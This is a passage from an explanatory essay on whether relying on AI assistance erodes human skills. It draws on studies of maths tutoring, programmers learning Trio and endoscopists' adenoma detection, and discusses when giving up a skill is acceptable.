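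In the second experiment, participants who said they had mostly asked the AI for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent. Shen and Tamkin found the same pattern among programmers, but in both studies people chose how to use the AI. Participants who had access but said they never used it solved 89 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for those without access. Having an AI they didn't use is unlikely to have taught them more, so they were probably better or more determined to begin with.

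*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports less discouraging results. People playing a board game finished with more discs when they had AI help (27.3 versus 21.5), but had no reliable advantage in later rounds without it. Among those who had received help, the ones who did best with AI tended to do worse alone. The group that had received help also rated their unaided play more highly than people who had never had help rated theirs.

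*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a clearly positive result from an experiment with 274 people. Those who received mathematics help written by ChatGPT improved by 17 per cent, compared with 1.85 per cent for those who received no help. GPT Tutor may have looked less impressive partly because it was compared with having notes and a textbook, which is a harder standard to beat than no help.

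Better models may not solve the problem by themselves. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pooled earlier studies, found no significant difference in learning between versions of ChatGPT, even though the later version was better at reasoning. Changing the interface seems more promising. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that people left less of the thinking to an AI when feedback encouraged them to think about how they were using it. But getting people to perform better later than those who never had AI is a further challenge, according to the paper.

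### Experienced doctors after AI arrived

Programmers learning Trio had no skill with it to lose. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, camera examinations of the large bowel. Late in 2021, their four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared how often the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in roughly the three months before the change and the three months after.

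| Period | Colonoscopies | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The clinics were in a randomised trial that switched the AI on or off by date, so the difference between the last two rows is fairly good evidence of the tool's effect. The before-and-after comparison was not randomised, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed to the drop.

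Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022. The clinics then took more patients from their waiting lists, and colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully, but Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long each examination took. The later patients were also slightly younger, which lowers detection, and more of them were men, which raises it. Detection still fell after adjusting for age and sex. The fall was largest in the two clinics that had started with the highest detection rates, as would happen if those rates had been high partly by chance. Comparing all the clinics in the study with others that never introduced the AI would have helped rule out some of these explanations.

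The last row of the table adds to the doubt. If the doctors had only become worse at working alone, detection with AI should have stayed at 28.4 per cent or risen. It fell to 25.3 per cent, although the drop could be due to chance. Perhaps the doctors paid less attention whether or not the AI was on, or perhaps the cause had nothing to do with AI.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review, also objects that although the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell, the fall wasn't statistically significant. The average dropped from 0.54 to 0.43, about a fifth, the same proportion as the fall in the detection rate, so the lack of significance is less reassuring than it sounds. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, but they were rare in both periods.

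Other studies of colonoscopy don't settle whether doctors lose skill by using AI. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, another review, calls the evidence inconsistent and cites a prospective trial in which doctors' skills neither improved nor declined. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* interprets a study by Okumura and colleagues as a sign that doctors learn from using the AI. The worry that experienced doctors will lose skill is reasonable but unproven.

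### When people can afford to lose a skill

Even a real loss of skill may not matter. Many people are worse at mental arithmetic because they have calculators, but few would give up the calculator to get the skill back. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that pooled evidence from earlier technologies mostly goes against the fear of deskilling, and that people with AI are often more capable than they were before.

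The colonoscopy figures can show how such a trade might work. Suppose the fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent is real and permanent. Suppose also that AI raises detection 8.1 points above the original rate, to 36.5 per cent, which is the average gain in 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite. If a clinic uses AI in a share *p* of its colonoscopies, it finds more adenomas than it did originally when

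36.5*p* + 22.4(1 − *p*) > 28.4, or *p* > 0.43.

So a clinic that used AI more than 43 per cent of the time would get better results overall, even though its doctors had become worse at working without it. The Polish clinics saw no such gain, but the calculation shows that a tool can be worth using even if it weakens a skill. It may not be worth using when people still need that skill to check the AI's work, cope with an emergency or train their successors.

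Bastani and colleagues say the comparison with calculators fails partly because people seldom have to check a calculator, whereas GPT Base was wrong about half the time. Newer models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, so the case for dropping some mathematical skills is getting stronger. The case is still weak for work such as weighing conflicting studies, where an AI's errors are hard to see.

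People may not need every part of a skill to check AI's work. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing out of their quiz, partly because syntax errors are easy to fix with a web search or by asking an AI. They consider reading and debugging code much more important for supervising AI. But the programmers in their study seem to have learned debugging by writing code and making mistakes. A company that lets its staff stop writing code may therefore need to give them another way to practise finding errors.

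Emergencies matter most in work that can't wait. If a clinic's AI breaks down, the doctors can usually postpone a routine colonoscopy, but a pilot whose autopilot fails has to fly the aircraft. According to Bastani and colleagues, over-reliance on autopilot led the US Federal Aviation Administration to recommend in 2013 that pilots use it as little as possible. An average like the one for the clinic is a poor guide in such work, because one rare failure can do more harm than years of small improvements do good. Bainbridge wanted operators to keep practising manual control for the same reason.

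The need for successors is easy to overlook because the harm appears late. A team may be relying on people who once did the work by hand, as the automated plants in Bainbridge's account did. While the education analyst is there to catch the agent's mistakes, the team's work looks as good as ever, so her manager has little reason to give a junior colleague slower, unaided practice. Shen and Tamkin warn that junior staff under time pressure may finish tasks with AI at the expense of learning. Good AI tutors also need human experts. The solutions and common mistakes in GPT Tutor's instructions came from teachers who knew the mathematics and had seen pupils get it wrong.
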